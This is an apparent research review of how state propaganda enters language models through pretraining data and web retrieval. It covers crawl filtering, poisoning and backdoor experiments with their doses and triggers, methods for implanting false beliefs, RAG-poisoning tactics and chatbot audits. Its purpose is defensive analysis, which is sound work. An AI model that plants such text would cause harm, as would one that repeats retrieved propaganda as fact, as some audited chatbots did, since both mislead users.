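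Glassbridge is a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names. Its pages use scripts to load their text, so Common Crawl saved the pages without the articles. DFRLab checked several of the saved pages and found no article text in any of them. A developer whose crawler runs scripts could still collect the articles.

The firms' sites also carry paid press releases as ordinary text, and these survived better. Llama reproduced, almost word for word, a release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about its Iraq War documentary. It also reproduced phone numbers and web addresses from other companies' announcements. Llama may have learned the CGTN release from PR Newswire, which also distributed it. But the contrast suggests that an operation's web template can matter more to whether its pages survive than its politics or budget.

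Brandizzi's blog post *The Digital Poisoners* tries to trace Pravda into a filtered corpus, but its numbers are hard to use. Brandizzi, a researcher who has worked on training language models, searched for 306 domains in Nemotron, a corpus from the chipmaker NVIDIA. He found 21,998 documents in its high-quality portion, or 30 per million, against 2 per million in the low-quality portion. If all of these documents were propaganda, the quality filter would be promoting it.

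The documents Brandizzi found in Common Crawl probably weren't from the Pravda network. The same search found nearly 880,000 documents from 2020, three years before the first Pravda portals for Western countries, and about a third of the non-English documents were in Slovak. Slovakia has a long-established daily newspaper called *Pravda*, so the search very likely picked up unrelated newspapers. Brandizzi classed only 2.68% of the documents from Common Crawl as hardcore propaganda. At most, his figures are evidence that text resembling a newspaper does well in quality filters.

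The reliable pages that could outnumber propaganda are also becoming harder to crawl. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file used it to bar at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) warns that this imbalance may push training data towards low-quality or polarised content.

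Li and colleagues found what looks like the same effect among state and public broadcasters. In English FineWeb, the share of these broadcasters' pages that came from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the rise came in late 2024, when the number of pages from independent outlets such as public broadcasters fell several-fold. Li and colleagues attribute this to publishers opting out of crawling.

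The trend is smaller as a share of the whole corpus. State and public media together fell from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19%, so controlled outlets went from about 0.14% to about 0.18%. Li and colleagues also apply 2025 labels to every year, which counts all of Voice of America's output as government-controlled. With 2022 labels, the controlled share of state and public media rises from 33% to 82%. Controlled outlets have therefore barely increased their presence, but the corpus now contains proportionally far less independent public broadcasting to balance them.

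### What developers can filter

Common Crawl leaves the filtering to others. According to the Mozilla Foundation, it does not remove hate speech, because some researchers want to study it. DFRLab advises developers to audit the archive for known propaganda before they train on it. It thinks this matters most for smaller developers and those who release their models' weights, because they rely more on public data and are less likely to check it thoroughly.

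General-purpose defences against planted pages are difficult on the open web. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) contrasts the open web with Wikipedia, where editors eventually undo most vandalism. The paper estimates that giving editors a day instead of five minutes to correct an article before it enters a downloadable snapshot would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Common Crawl has no such editors and no trusted original to compare a page with, so the paper calls any judgement about which domains to trust "ad-hoc at best". It also considers accepting an item only if many different websites carry it. That might stop a lone attacker, but it would be a poor defence against the Pravda network, whose operators put the same articles on dozens of sites.

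Software that looks for statistically unusual text can also miss a well-written false claim, because such a claim is not unusual. In a test described in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), most versions of the detectors caught none of the 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones. The test used a small set of mathematics exercises for later training, and detection might work better on a large corpus, where a campaign leaves more traces. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports success against a range of attacks by looking for patterns that many poisoned examples share, but it was designed for images with captions, and its makers call it a useful defence without guarantees.

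Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could limit planted comments by removing comments during text extraction or filtering them separately from the main page. Developers could also give less weight to pages that accept posts without an account, or compare successive crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. Removing every comment would keep all planted ones out of the training data but also discard a lot of useful discussion. Website owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, and moderating comments.

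Tilde has done more than most developers to filter out propaganda. Bergmanis and colleagues trained its 30-billion-parameter model, TildeOpen, on text in 34 European languages. They removed blacklisted domains in every language, including Russian state outlets under EU sanctions and the Pravda network. They describe removing the sanctioned domains as a legal duty rather than an editorial choice.

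The remaining Russian text still contained a good deal of anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western propaganda. The team therefore sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics, using a statistical method that groups documents by the words they tend to share, and deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. The team justified the deletion by arguing that Russian law makes the published debate one-sided. Publicly opposing the war in Ukraine, for example, can bring up to 15 years in prison, so text on the subject from inside Russia disproportionately repeats the state's position.

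That is a reasonable argument for treating Russian text differently, but the filter is crude. It selects documents by subject, so it is as likely to remove an exiled journalist's report on the war as a Kremlin statement about it. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, including forum discussions, and they warn that the model may still repeat Russian propaganda. They ran no political bias tests, partly because suitable ones do not exist for many of their languages, so their results don't show whether the filter changed the model's answers. Such a filter would also do more harm in a language with less text. State-controlled outlets supply about a tenth of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb2, by Li and colleagues' figures, and a developer who removed those pages might struggle to replace them.

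One advantage of the topic filter over a list of domains is that it works wherever the text appears. DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers* counted more than 3.7 million copies of news reports and Telegram posts on the Pravda network's domains. Blocking those domains removes the copies but leaves the originals, along with any other site that republished them. Sanctions lists cover some of the original publishers, such as RT, but not every Telegram channel or small website that repeats them. The same problem arises with state-scripted news that other outlets run without a label.

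Developers could search for the text itself. CheckFirst, a Finnish company, maintains a public dataset of the Pravda network's output, updated hourly, which might help developers find copies on other sites. Exact matching would miss translations, though, and the Pravda portals translate much of what they copy. It would also miss a blog post that retells a Pravda story in the blogger's own words.

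## How much planted text changes a trained model

Some planted pages will get through curation. To change a model, some published experiments used only 100 short passages, and others used a million or more. The numbers vary so much partly because the researchers planted different kinds of things.

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, usually a string too rare for anyone to type by accident. For example, an attacker might teach a model to output nonsense whenever a prompt contains a certain made-up word. A changed belief has no trigger, so an attacker who wants a model to state that bees need no food stores in winter must get it to do so however anyone words the question. Researchers use "belief" here to mean a claim that a model consistently treats as true. The same experiments often cover preferences too, such as favouring one brand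 over another.

This difference affects how much planted text an attacker needs. In pretraining, training on a passage adjusts the model's weights to make that passage's words more probable. The made-up word appears only in the attacker's documents, so no other text trains the model to respond to it differently. The claim about bees, however, competes with every page in the corpus about keeping a hive through the winter, including the beekeeper's.

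### The 250-document result

The best-known number comes from a backdoor experiment in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through each corpus. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

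The study measured success by the increase in perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the attack needed no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's corpus and 0.00016% of the largest's.

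Souly and colleagues concluded that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share of the corpus. They found the same pattern when they resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model with a different backdoor, which switched its output from English to German, and when they fine-tuned finished assistants (trained them further on a small dataset) to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the corpus, which would become harder as corpora grew.

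In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models a secret response to a secret prompt by poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens in the training corpus. Neither the prompt nor the response appeared in the corpus, so a developer who searched it for the response would not find it.

The gibberish experiment does not show that 250 articles can plant a narrative. It used a private trigger, whereas an article about the war in Ukraine uses the same names and places as thousands of other articles, many of which contradict it. The experiment contained nothing comparable to those competing articles. Souly and colleagues also say that more complex behaviours might need more data, and that they did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Graf and colleagues still use 250 documents as the target for their comment attack, even though many of the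 comments they have in mind make ordinary claims. Propaganda networks publish far more than 250 articles in a day, and if the number needed stays constant, bigger corpora offer no protection.

### Brand preferences in small models

Graf and colleagues ran a training experiment closer to what a marketer or propagandist would want. They wrote short passages favouring Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna, giving reasons such as comfort or safety. They then pretrained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text in which passages about one of these pairs made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. Finally, they instruction-tuned the models on data with no planted text.

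To test a model, the researchers took sentences favouring the planted brand, swapped the two brand names, and checked how often the model gave the original a higher probability than the swapped version. They used 20 examples per brand pair, all kept out of training. A score of 50% means no preference. The clean 1.3-billion-parameter base model scored 52.5%. The lowest dose of planted text raised this by 11.2 points and the highest by 19.0, so a hundred times more planted text less than doubled the effect.

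After instruction tuning, the lowest dose had shifted the score by 2.3 points, the middle dose by 3.3, and the highest by 2.6. With so few brands and test sentences, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Even the small percentages correspond to many passages. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so the lowest dose, 0.001%, is about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 passages of 50 tokens each. At the 0.13% inclusion rate Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, an attacker would need to try to comment on nearly 8 million crawled pages to get that many passages into a corpus. The highest dose corresponds to about a million passages. Each run used only 40 distinct passages, so even the lowest dose repeated each one around 250 times, which a spam filter might well detect.

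In tokens, though, the lowest dose was only slightly larger than the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues used. It would fill about 500 articles of 1,000 tokens each. The experiment used only short planted passages, so it doesn't show whether 500 long articles would work as well as 10,000 blunt comparisons.

The results before instruction tuning also somewhat support the idea that the amount of planted text matters more than its share of the training data. The table groups models that received similar amounts of planted text, even though its share of their training data differed by a factor of ten. The token counts are calculated from the model sizes, since each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter.

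| Model size | Planted share | Planted tokens | Shift before tuning (points) | Shift after tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | +16.0 | +5.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 | +2.7 |

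In the first and last groups, the larger model shifted about as much as the smaller one, even though it was trained on ten times as much other text. In the middle group it shifted less. So the extra text diluted the planted preference a little at most. This may be because so little of that text addressed the same question. Most pages about Citroën, for example, don't discuss whether its cars are better than Renault's on rural roads.

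After tuning, the larger model in each group retained less of the preference. The layout of the planted text also mattered. Graf and colleagues tried passages laid out as a chat, as questions and answers labelled "Q" and "A", and as plain text without labels. In the largest model, at the highest dose, the plain version shifted the score by 18.2 points before tuning and by −0.3 afterwards. This result is discouraging for an attacker because the plain version looks most like ordinary web comments. But part of the drop may come from the test, because the researchers tested each base model in the layout of its planted text and every tuned model in a chat layout.

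### False facts in larger models

Researchers studying larger models have mostly added false claims to a finished assistant, because pretraining a large model from scratch is expensive. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 synthetic documents about one false claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They did this separately for 24 false claims, including that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F).

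The synthetic documents imitated academic papers, news articles, textbooks and other genres. After training on them, the model used the wrong temperature in code for a smart oven, and the false fact also affected its estimates of bakeries' maintenance budgets. The model stuck to most of the planted facts even when the researchers told it that it had just trained on something false, and when a second model argued against the claim over four turns.

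Success depended heavily on how plausible the claim was. Invented recent events worked well, especially those dated after the model's original training data ended, because that data contained nothing to contradict them. Claims that conflicted with basic knowledge had less consistent effects. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law would use that law in physics problems, yet could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A made-up scandal about a minor official is therefore a more promising subject for propaganda than a well-documented war.

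Slocum and colleagues also compared their mixture of genres with paraphrases of a single description, and found that variety was a major reason the false fact carried over into related tasks. This puts an operation like the Pravda network at a disadvantage, because deduplication removes many of its copied articles and the remaining ones vary little. A campaign that had a language model write thousands of different articles could avoid both problems. Graf and colleagues' 40 passages also had little variety, which may be one reason tuning weakened the preference so easily, though they didn't test this.

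These experiments used a far higher proportion of planted text than a real campaign could achieve. Half of the documents in the fine-tuning mixture asserted the false fact, and there was no later post-training that could weaken the model's belief in it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a smaller model on 10,000 documents per fact and found that this also damaged its ability to distinguish real things from fictional ones. The results show that a large model can absorb a false fact thoroughly, but they give little indication of how many web pages that would take.

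Tian and Rizoiu's *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) provides the best evidence that a small number of passages can plant a narrative. The researchers used Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires that claimed police in New South Wales had made more than 180 arrests for arson. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers further trained a model on 256,000 tokens of text, including 100 passages from the posts, and asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

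Over three runs, 15 of 36 answers said people had been arrested for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Ten of the 12 prompts did not mention arson. So 100 passages were enough to change the model's account, although 100 documents had failed to plant Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor.

The bushfire passages were also much shorter, at about 45 tokens each compared with an average of 1,680. But they made up 1.76% of the training text, over 1,700 times Graf and colleagues' lowest share, and they came at the end of training, so no later text about the fires could weaken their effect.

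The answers also often repeated the planted story with a different number. Only seven of the 15 gave the figure of 183, while others gave 133, 18 or 13, so a developer who searched for the false number would have missed more than half of the false accounts. In a follow-up, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that gave the correct number, 24, but called the charges "arrests for arson" still produced false claims of arrests in 58.3% of answers. Passages that gave 183 but described the charges correctly produced no such claims.

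In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu found that direct questions can exaggerate the effect of planted text. They trained eight models, the largest with 48 billion parameters, on 1,000 statements per country such as "The capital of France is Berlin". When tested directly, the models preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. Each model then answered seven yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight cities. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often for these models than for models trained on true statements. This fits the finding about variety, since the planted text was a bare statement in a few set forms.

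### Whether later training removes the effect

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) provided the earliest evidence that planted preferences can survive post-training, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which they had planted. The planted text consisted of chats in which an assistant favoured one product over another or gave a wrong answer to a factual comparison. After instruction tuning and further training on preferred answers, these models still favoured the planted answers more than models trained without the planted text did. For instance, the 7-billion-parameter model generated the false claim that Texas was slightly smaller than California.

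Zhang and colleagues also report that poisoning can persist at a dose of 0.001%, but they tested that dose only with a gibberish backdoor. Their planted preferences made up 0.1% of the corpus and covered 100 different comparisons. If they divided that text evenly, each comparison received about a million tokens, or 0.001% of the corpus, the same share as Graf and colleagues' lowest dose.

A heavier dose therefore probably doesn't explain why the preferences survived in one experiment and mostly disappeared in the other. The post-training data differed, which might explain it. The results may also conflict less than they seem to, because Zhang and colleagues counted any measurable difference from a clean model as persistence, so a remaining shift of two or three points could qualify.

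Post-training can also hide an effect without removing it. Zhang and colleagues planted a backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests. Safety training stopped it from working, but the trigger still often made the models produce incoherent text. Tests of false facts can also miss an effect. Tian and Rizoiu found that some models wrote the false claim in their answers even though they rated the true one as more probable in a direct comparison. Graf and colleagues relied on comparisons of that kind, so a tuned model that scored near zero might still recommend the planted brand.

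Further training on ordinary text slowly weakened Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor. But when Tian and Rizoiu trained a model further on text that left out the affected countries, the number of prompts on which it gave a false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. The lack of contradicting text can't fully explain why the false claims persisted, because the backdoor weakened even though the clean text in that experiment did not contain its trigger.

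Training on the truth worked better, at least for direct questions. In one version of the capitals experiment, the false statements had replaced the true ones. After correction, the models preferred the right capital at least 96.4% of the time, but picked the right card in only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than chance. Clean models that received the same corrections picked the right card in 88.4% of games. In another version, the false statements appeared alongside the true ones, as they would on the web, and accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 82.7% during correction. The alarming result therefore depends on the truth being missing from the corpus. The researchers also ran these corrections on only a few models.

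### What remains untested at frontier scale

None of these experiments planted text in the pretraining data of a model with more than 13 billion parameters, and those that planted preferences or false claims in pretraining used models with 7 billion or fewer. None of them gave a model the long post-training that a commercial assistant receives. The evidence on model size is also mixed. Instruction tuning removed more of the brand preference from larger models, but Slocum and colleagues found that fine-tuning planted false facts at least as well in larger models as in smaller ones.

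The most important unknown for a real campaign is whether the effect on a belief depends on the number of planted passages or on their share of the corpus. Olmo 3's corpus has 5.93 trillion tokens, which makes it over 100 times larger than the one Graf and colleagues used for their largest model. If the effect depends on the number, 10,000 short passages might still shift a base model's brand preference. The same shift would take about 1.2 million passages if it depends on the share, and at the estimated inclusion rate, the campaign would have to try to plant text on roughly 900 million crawled pages.

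The amount of competing text probably also matters. *Layer of Truth* (2025) describes a way to study this by further training an existing model on true and false versions of the same claims, with the false share ranging from 10% to 100%. Doing the same in pretraining would show how much true text it takes to cancel out a given number of false pages.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large pretraining runs, at several doses, and check which still work in the finished assistant. Developers could do the same with harmless false claims, but they would need to include some that the rest of the corpus contradicts.

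## Planted pages read at the moment of answering

To reach an answer through retrieval, a planted page only has to come up in a search and supply text that the model uses. It does not have to survive a developer's quality filters or months of later training. Retrieval is also easier to study than training, because anyone can question a commercial assistant and read its answers. Researchers have repeatedly tested assistants on Russian claims, and the rates they report range from 5% to about 70%. Some of that variation comes from differences between chatbots, but much of it comes from which questions the researchers asked and what they counted.

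### From a search result to an answer

In July 2026, Russia's Ministry of Defence announced that its troops had taken Volnoye, a village in Ukraine's Dnipropetrovsk region. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that the claim was false. The researchers asked two assistants with web search whether Russia had taken control of the village.

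An assistant asked about the ministry's recent claim that Russia had taken Volnoye has to search the web, and its query will almost certainly include the village's name. Mainstream outlets rarely write about villages that nobody has captured, so the matching reports came from Russian state-aligned sites, and the software added them to the model's input. Mistral Large replied that Russia had taken the village, citing the ministry without any warning. Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the claim to the ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation.

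In both cases, the search found pages about the right village. The difficulty was judging whether to believe them, and Mistral's model did this inconsistently. When GDI asked it the same question eight times, its answers ranged from saying there was no evidence of a capture to stating the capture as fact.

A publisher can exploit this process by using the exact words people are likely to search for, optimising the page to rank well, and posting the claim on several sites so that a model looking for a second source finds another copy. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, calls this "RAG poisoning", after retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for answering from fetched pages. A study Miller co-wrote for the British think tank Demos found chatbots citing one Russian operation's material through 437 different links across a group of connected sites.

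The links under an answer do not show everything the model used. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so the researchers had to check the text of each answer for the sources it named. Studies that count only links can therefore miss some of a planted page's influence.

### Data voids and smaller languages

A data void is a topic or query with few reliable pages, so whoever publishes on it dominates the results. The term comes from research on search engines. The easiest way to create one is to invent a person or an event, because nobody else will write about the invention until a fact-checker notices it.

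*AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes such a case. After Russia struck the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025, Russian state media reported that the strike had killed a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen. Denmark's military denied that he existed. The name had previously been associated only with an obscure 19th-century immigrant to America, so searches for it now led to the false story, and chatbots from You.com and Meta repeated it. Sadeghi, an editor at NewsGuard, contrasts this with the massacre in Bucha, which reporters from many countries had documented. All the leading chatbots except China's DeepSeek correctly identified the massacre as a Russian atrocity.

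Voids are more common in smaller languages. Fact-checkers may debunk a false story in English within days but never in Danish. According to Sadeghi, tests by the Times of London and a Nordic research group found chatbots especially likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. A good assistant can partly make up for this by searching in other languages. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, described a case in which an assistant found the only debunking of a conspiracy theory, written in Turkish, and summarised it for him.

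But the size of a language is only part of the explanation. NewsGuard found that chatbots did worse in Russian, Chinese and Spanish, all among the world's most widely spoken languages. Sadeghi blames weak fact-checking, limited press freedom and a large volume of state-affiliated news. Results may differ little among the big western European languages. In *Talking points*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), Maristany de las Casas (2025) tested four chatbots in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 9 of 60 answers in French and German, the lowest rate, and 12 of 60 in Spanish and Italian.

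### NewsGuard's audit and the reply from academics

In March 2025, NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's claims a third of the time. Newspapers quoted the figure widely, and much of the later debate over LLM grooming has been about whether it is right.

The analysts chose 15 false claims that the network had spread and put each one to every chatbot in three ways. In the "innocent" version, they asked about the claim neutrally. In the "leading" version, they asked for details as if the claim were true. In the "malign" version, they tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting round its safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. The analysts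 counted an answer as repeating the claim even if it included a warning to be cautious.

NewsGuard attributed these results to deliberate infiltration by the network, but only 56 of the 450 answers linked to Pravda stories containing false claims, and some of those debunked the claim. Since 151 answers repeated a false claim, at least 95 of them did so without linking to such a story. Two of the ten chatbots never cite sources, which explains some of these cases. Other answers may have drawn on the Russian outlets that Pravda copies, or on training data.

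In October, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) published a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, the audit on which the University of Technology Sydney commentary relied. They tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok on 22 April 2025 with 13 English prompts. Five came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned broad Kremlin claims that the media had widely debunked, and five closely matched details found only in Pravda stories, such as claims about particular biological laboratories. The researchers entered each prompt into each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers.

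They scored separately whether an answer confirmed the false claim and whether it cited a Pravda site. Only 21 answers (5%) confirmed a claim, 34 (8%) cited Pravda, and just four did both. Most of the Pravda citations came from Copilot, while Gemini confirmed false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers. Of the 30 answers that cited Pravda without supporting the claim, about two-thirds either warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to known disinformation. The rest presented Pravda as one side of a set of conflicting reports, without debunking the claim.

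Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full list of prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and for counting false claims repeated with a disclaimer together with those repeated outright. The first criticism is fair. The second applies at most to the malign prompts, a third of the total, though NewsGuard did not publish a separate rate for them. The third probably accounts for little of the gap. In NewsGuard's similar 2024 audit, which counted answers with disclaimers separately, 152 of 570 answers repeated a false claim outright and another 29 repeated it with a disclaimer, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*. If the proportions were similar in 2025, leaving out the answers with disclaimers would reduce NewsGuard's rate only from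 about 34% to 28%.

The wording of the questions probably matters more. NewsGuard's best-known prompt was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", about Donald Trump's social network, which had never been available in Ukraine. Six of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim. Alyukov and colleagues' appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), lists a neutral version, "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which produced no Pravda references. The studies also tested different sets of chatbots, and NewsGuard did not release results for each one, so readers cannot compare the four that both studies tested.

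The two sides also disagree about the cause. Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that successful grooming would make Pravda references appear in answers to all kinds of questions, while data voids would make them appear mainly in answers about obscure subjects. All 34 came from NewsGuard's prompts and the very specific ones, and none from the three broad claims. The researchers concluded that the references reflected gaps in information rather than manipulation.

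This test cannot separate the two explanations, because a gap in coverage can explain why a Pravda page appeared in an answer but not why someone published it. A search index ranks planted pages against everything else on a subject, so even a deliberate and successful campaign would show up mainly where it had little competition. The researchers considered whether Pravda might be targeting voids and thought it unlikely, because the network copies material regardless of whether Western media have covered the subject. But a network that copies everything will fill voids even if no one targets them.

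NewsGuard does not seem to have published a direct reply. Sadeghi's article, published four months before the academic paper, already treats data voids as something propagandists exploit. NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Crovitz, also blamed them in the commentary *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*. Both sides therefore accept that chatbots are most vulnerable where reliable coverage is thin. The evidence for that point is good, but the evidence for their other claims is much weaker. An audit of answers can't confirm the network's intent or rule out manipulation, though NewsGuard says its audit confirmed the intent. Researchers would learn more by comparing answers with and without Pravda pages in the search results.

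### What Latvia's Russian speakers were told

The largest audit so far concerns the Latvian parliamentary election of 2026. In the first public account of it, in September, Jānis Sārts, director of the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, told a magazine that someone had most likely deliberately poisoned language models in connection with the vote. The Latvian news site bb.lv reported in *При запросах о выборах в Латвии ИИ на русском чаще опирается на* (2026) that the centre had asked several models more than 50 questions and found that Russian propaganda influenced about 40% of the answers in Russian but very few in Latvian. Sārts said a similar test in another country had not produced the same result.

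The centre's full study reached a different conclusion two months later. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search and Google AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's results. In Russian, 34.6% of answers cited a source that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian.

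These citations did not become more frequent as the election approached, which is good evidence against a last-minute campaign. It doesn't rule out pages planted years earlier, which would raise the rate throughout. Sweden's 2026 election is a more informative comparison. There, 20.9% of Russian-language answers cited such sources. According to Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence*, the rate was no higher than 0.6% in Swedish, English, Arabic or Somali. Neither an operation aimed at Latvia nor a general weakness in minority languages can explain the Swedish result.

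Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly blame the way assistants choose sources, and the differences between products support this explanation. For Russian-language questions about Latvia, Defence24 reports rates of 57.5% for Gemini, 41.4% for Claude, 20% for Google AI Overviews and 16.8% for OpenAI Search. All four could draw on the same public web, and Gemini and AI Overviews both belong to Google. The researchers attribute the higher rate in Latvia than in Sweden partly to Latvia's Russian-language media, which Moscow has spent years trying to influence.

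The Pravda network supplied only 44 of 4,531 hostile-state citations, or 1%. The assistants far more often cited Russia's foreign ministry, the state news agency Sputnik, the Russian online encyclopedia Ruwiki and long-established Russian-language websites. The data-void explanation doesn't fit well either, because hostile-state citations were most common on well-documented topics. They appeared in 54.3% of answers about history, language and national minorities. The problem on those topics is an abundance of text from one side, which an assistant will keep finding if it searches only in Russian.

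An answer can cite these sources and still be accurate, and the researchers describe the answers as generally factual. A link to the Russian foreign ministry may help someone asking what Moscow thinks of Latvia's language laws, provided the answer makes clear what the source is. But of 773 answers that used selected Russian state media, only 42 named the outlet in the main text. Defence24 notes that the study did not show any effect on how people voted.

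### What the other 2026 audits counted

To find the hardest cases, GDI built its questions from claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets had barely covered. It then collected 128 answers on contested or false claims from each of two models. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%, including answers that went on to challenge it. Among the answers that repeated the claim, Claude flagged or contradicted it in 60% and Mistral in 20%. Claude presented it as true in 28% of these answers and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. Mistral therefore misled the user considerably more often, even though the two models repeated claims at nearly the same rate.

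The Demos study concerned the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned organisation founded by the late Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. Miller reports that 16.6% of 3,000 answers from five models served the operation's purpose and another 30.9% used its claims without flagging the source. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian summary, adds that 52% directly rebutted the claims. The failure rate is 17% if only the first group counts as failures, or 48% if answers that didn't flag the source also count.

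The flyingpenguin blog post *Haversack of RAG* objects that Demos asked leading questions about invented stories and did not show that Russia built the sites to manipulate AI. Demos's evidence of intent includes its finding that 98% of the pages it checked let AI crawlers extract unlimited text, but like the Pravda network's sitemap, this could be ordinary search optimisation. The objection about leading questions is a reason not to apply the 16.6% rate to ordinary users, although some people do ask questions that assume a false story is true.

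NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) has the best comparison with ordinary search. NPR, the American broadcaster, and NewsGuard took 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunking only if it corrected the falsehood at the beginning, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. NPR counted answers that mixed good and bad information as failures, including one from Meta AI that presented a fabricated magazine report as real and raised doubts only in its sixth paragraph.

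For the comparison with search, NPR counted only the worst failures. A chatbot failed if it did not challenge the story at all, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, but the AI summaries on search pages failed more often. The chatbots cited state media at roughly the same rate as the search results. Seeding may therefore be less of a new danger than the audits of chatbots suggest, because someone who didn't ask a chatbot would probably have used a search engine.

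The NPR results also do not show how much chatbots have improved since NewsGuard's 2025 audit, in which chatbots debunked 48% of claims, because the later test had no malign prompts and used fewer chatbots. Google objected that the test questions were "rare", which is a reasonable criticism of nearly every audit discussed here.

### Why the rates are so far apart

The table compares the main audits. An answer "cites" a source if it uses or links to it, "repeats" a claim if it includes it, and "endorses" a claim if it presents it as true.

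| Audit | Questions | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts, some very obscure | Endorses a false claim | 5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | The same prompts | Cites Pravda | 8% |
| Miller (Demos) | Claims from one sanctioned foundation | Serves the operation's purpose | 16.6% |
| Maristany de las Casas (ISD) | Neutral, biased and malicious questions on the war | Cites a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
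| NPR | Neutral and leading questions on false stories | Does not fully debunk the story | About 25% |
| NewsGuard | Innocent, leading and malign prompts on Pravda claims | Repeats the claim without debunking it | 33.55% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Election questions in Russian about Latvia | Cites a hostile-state source | 34.6% |
| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeats the claim, even if it is then contradicted | 70–71% |

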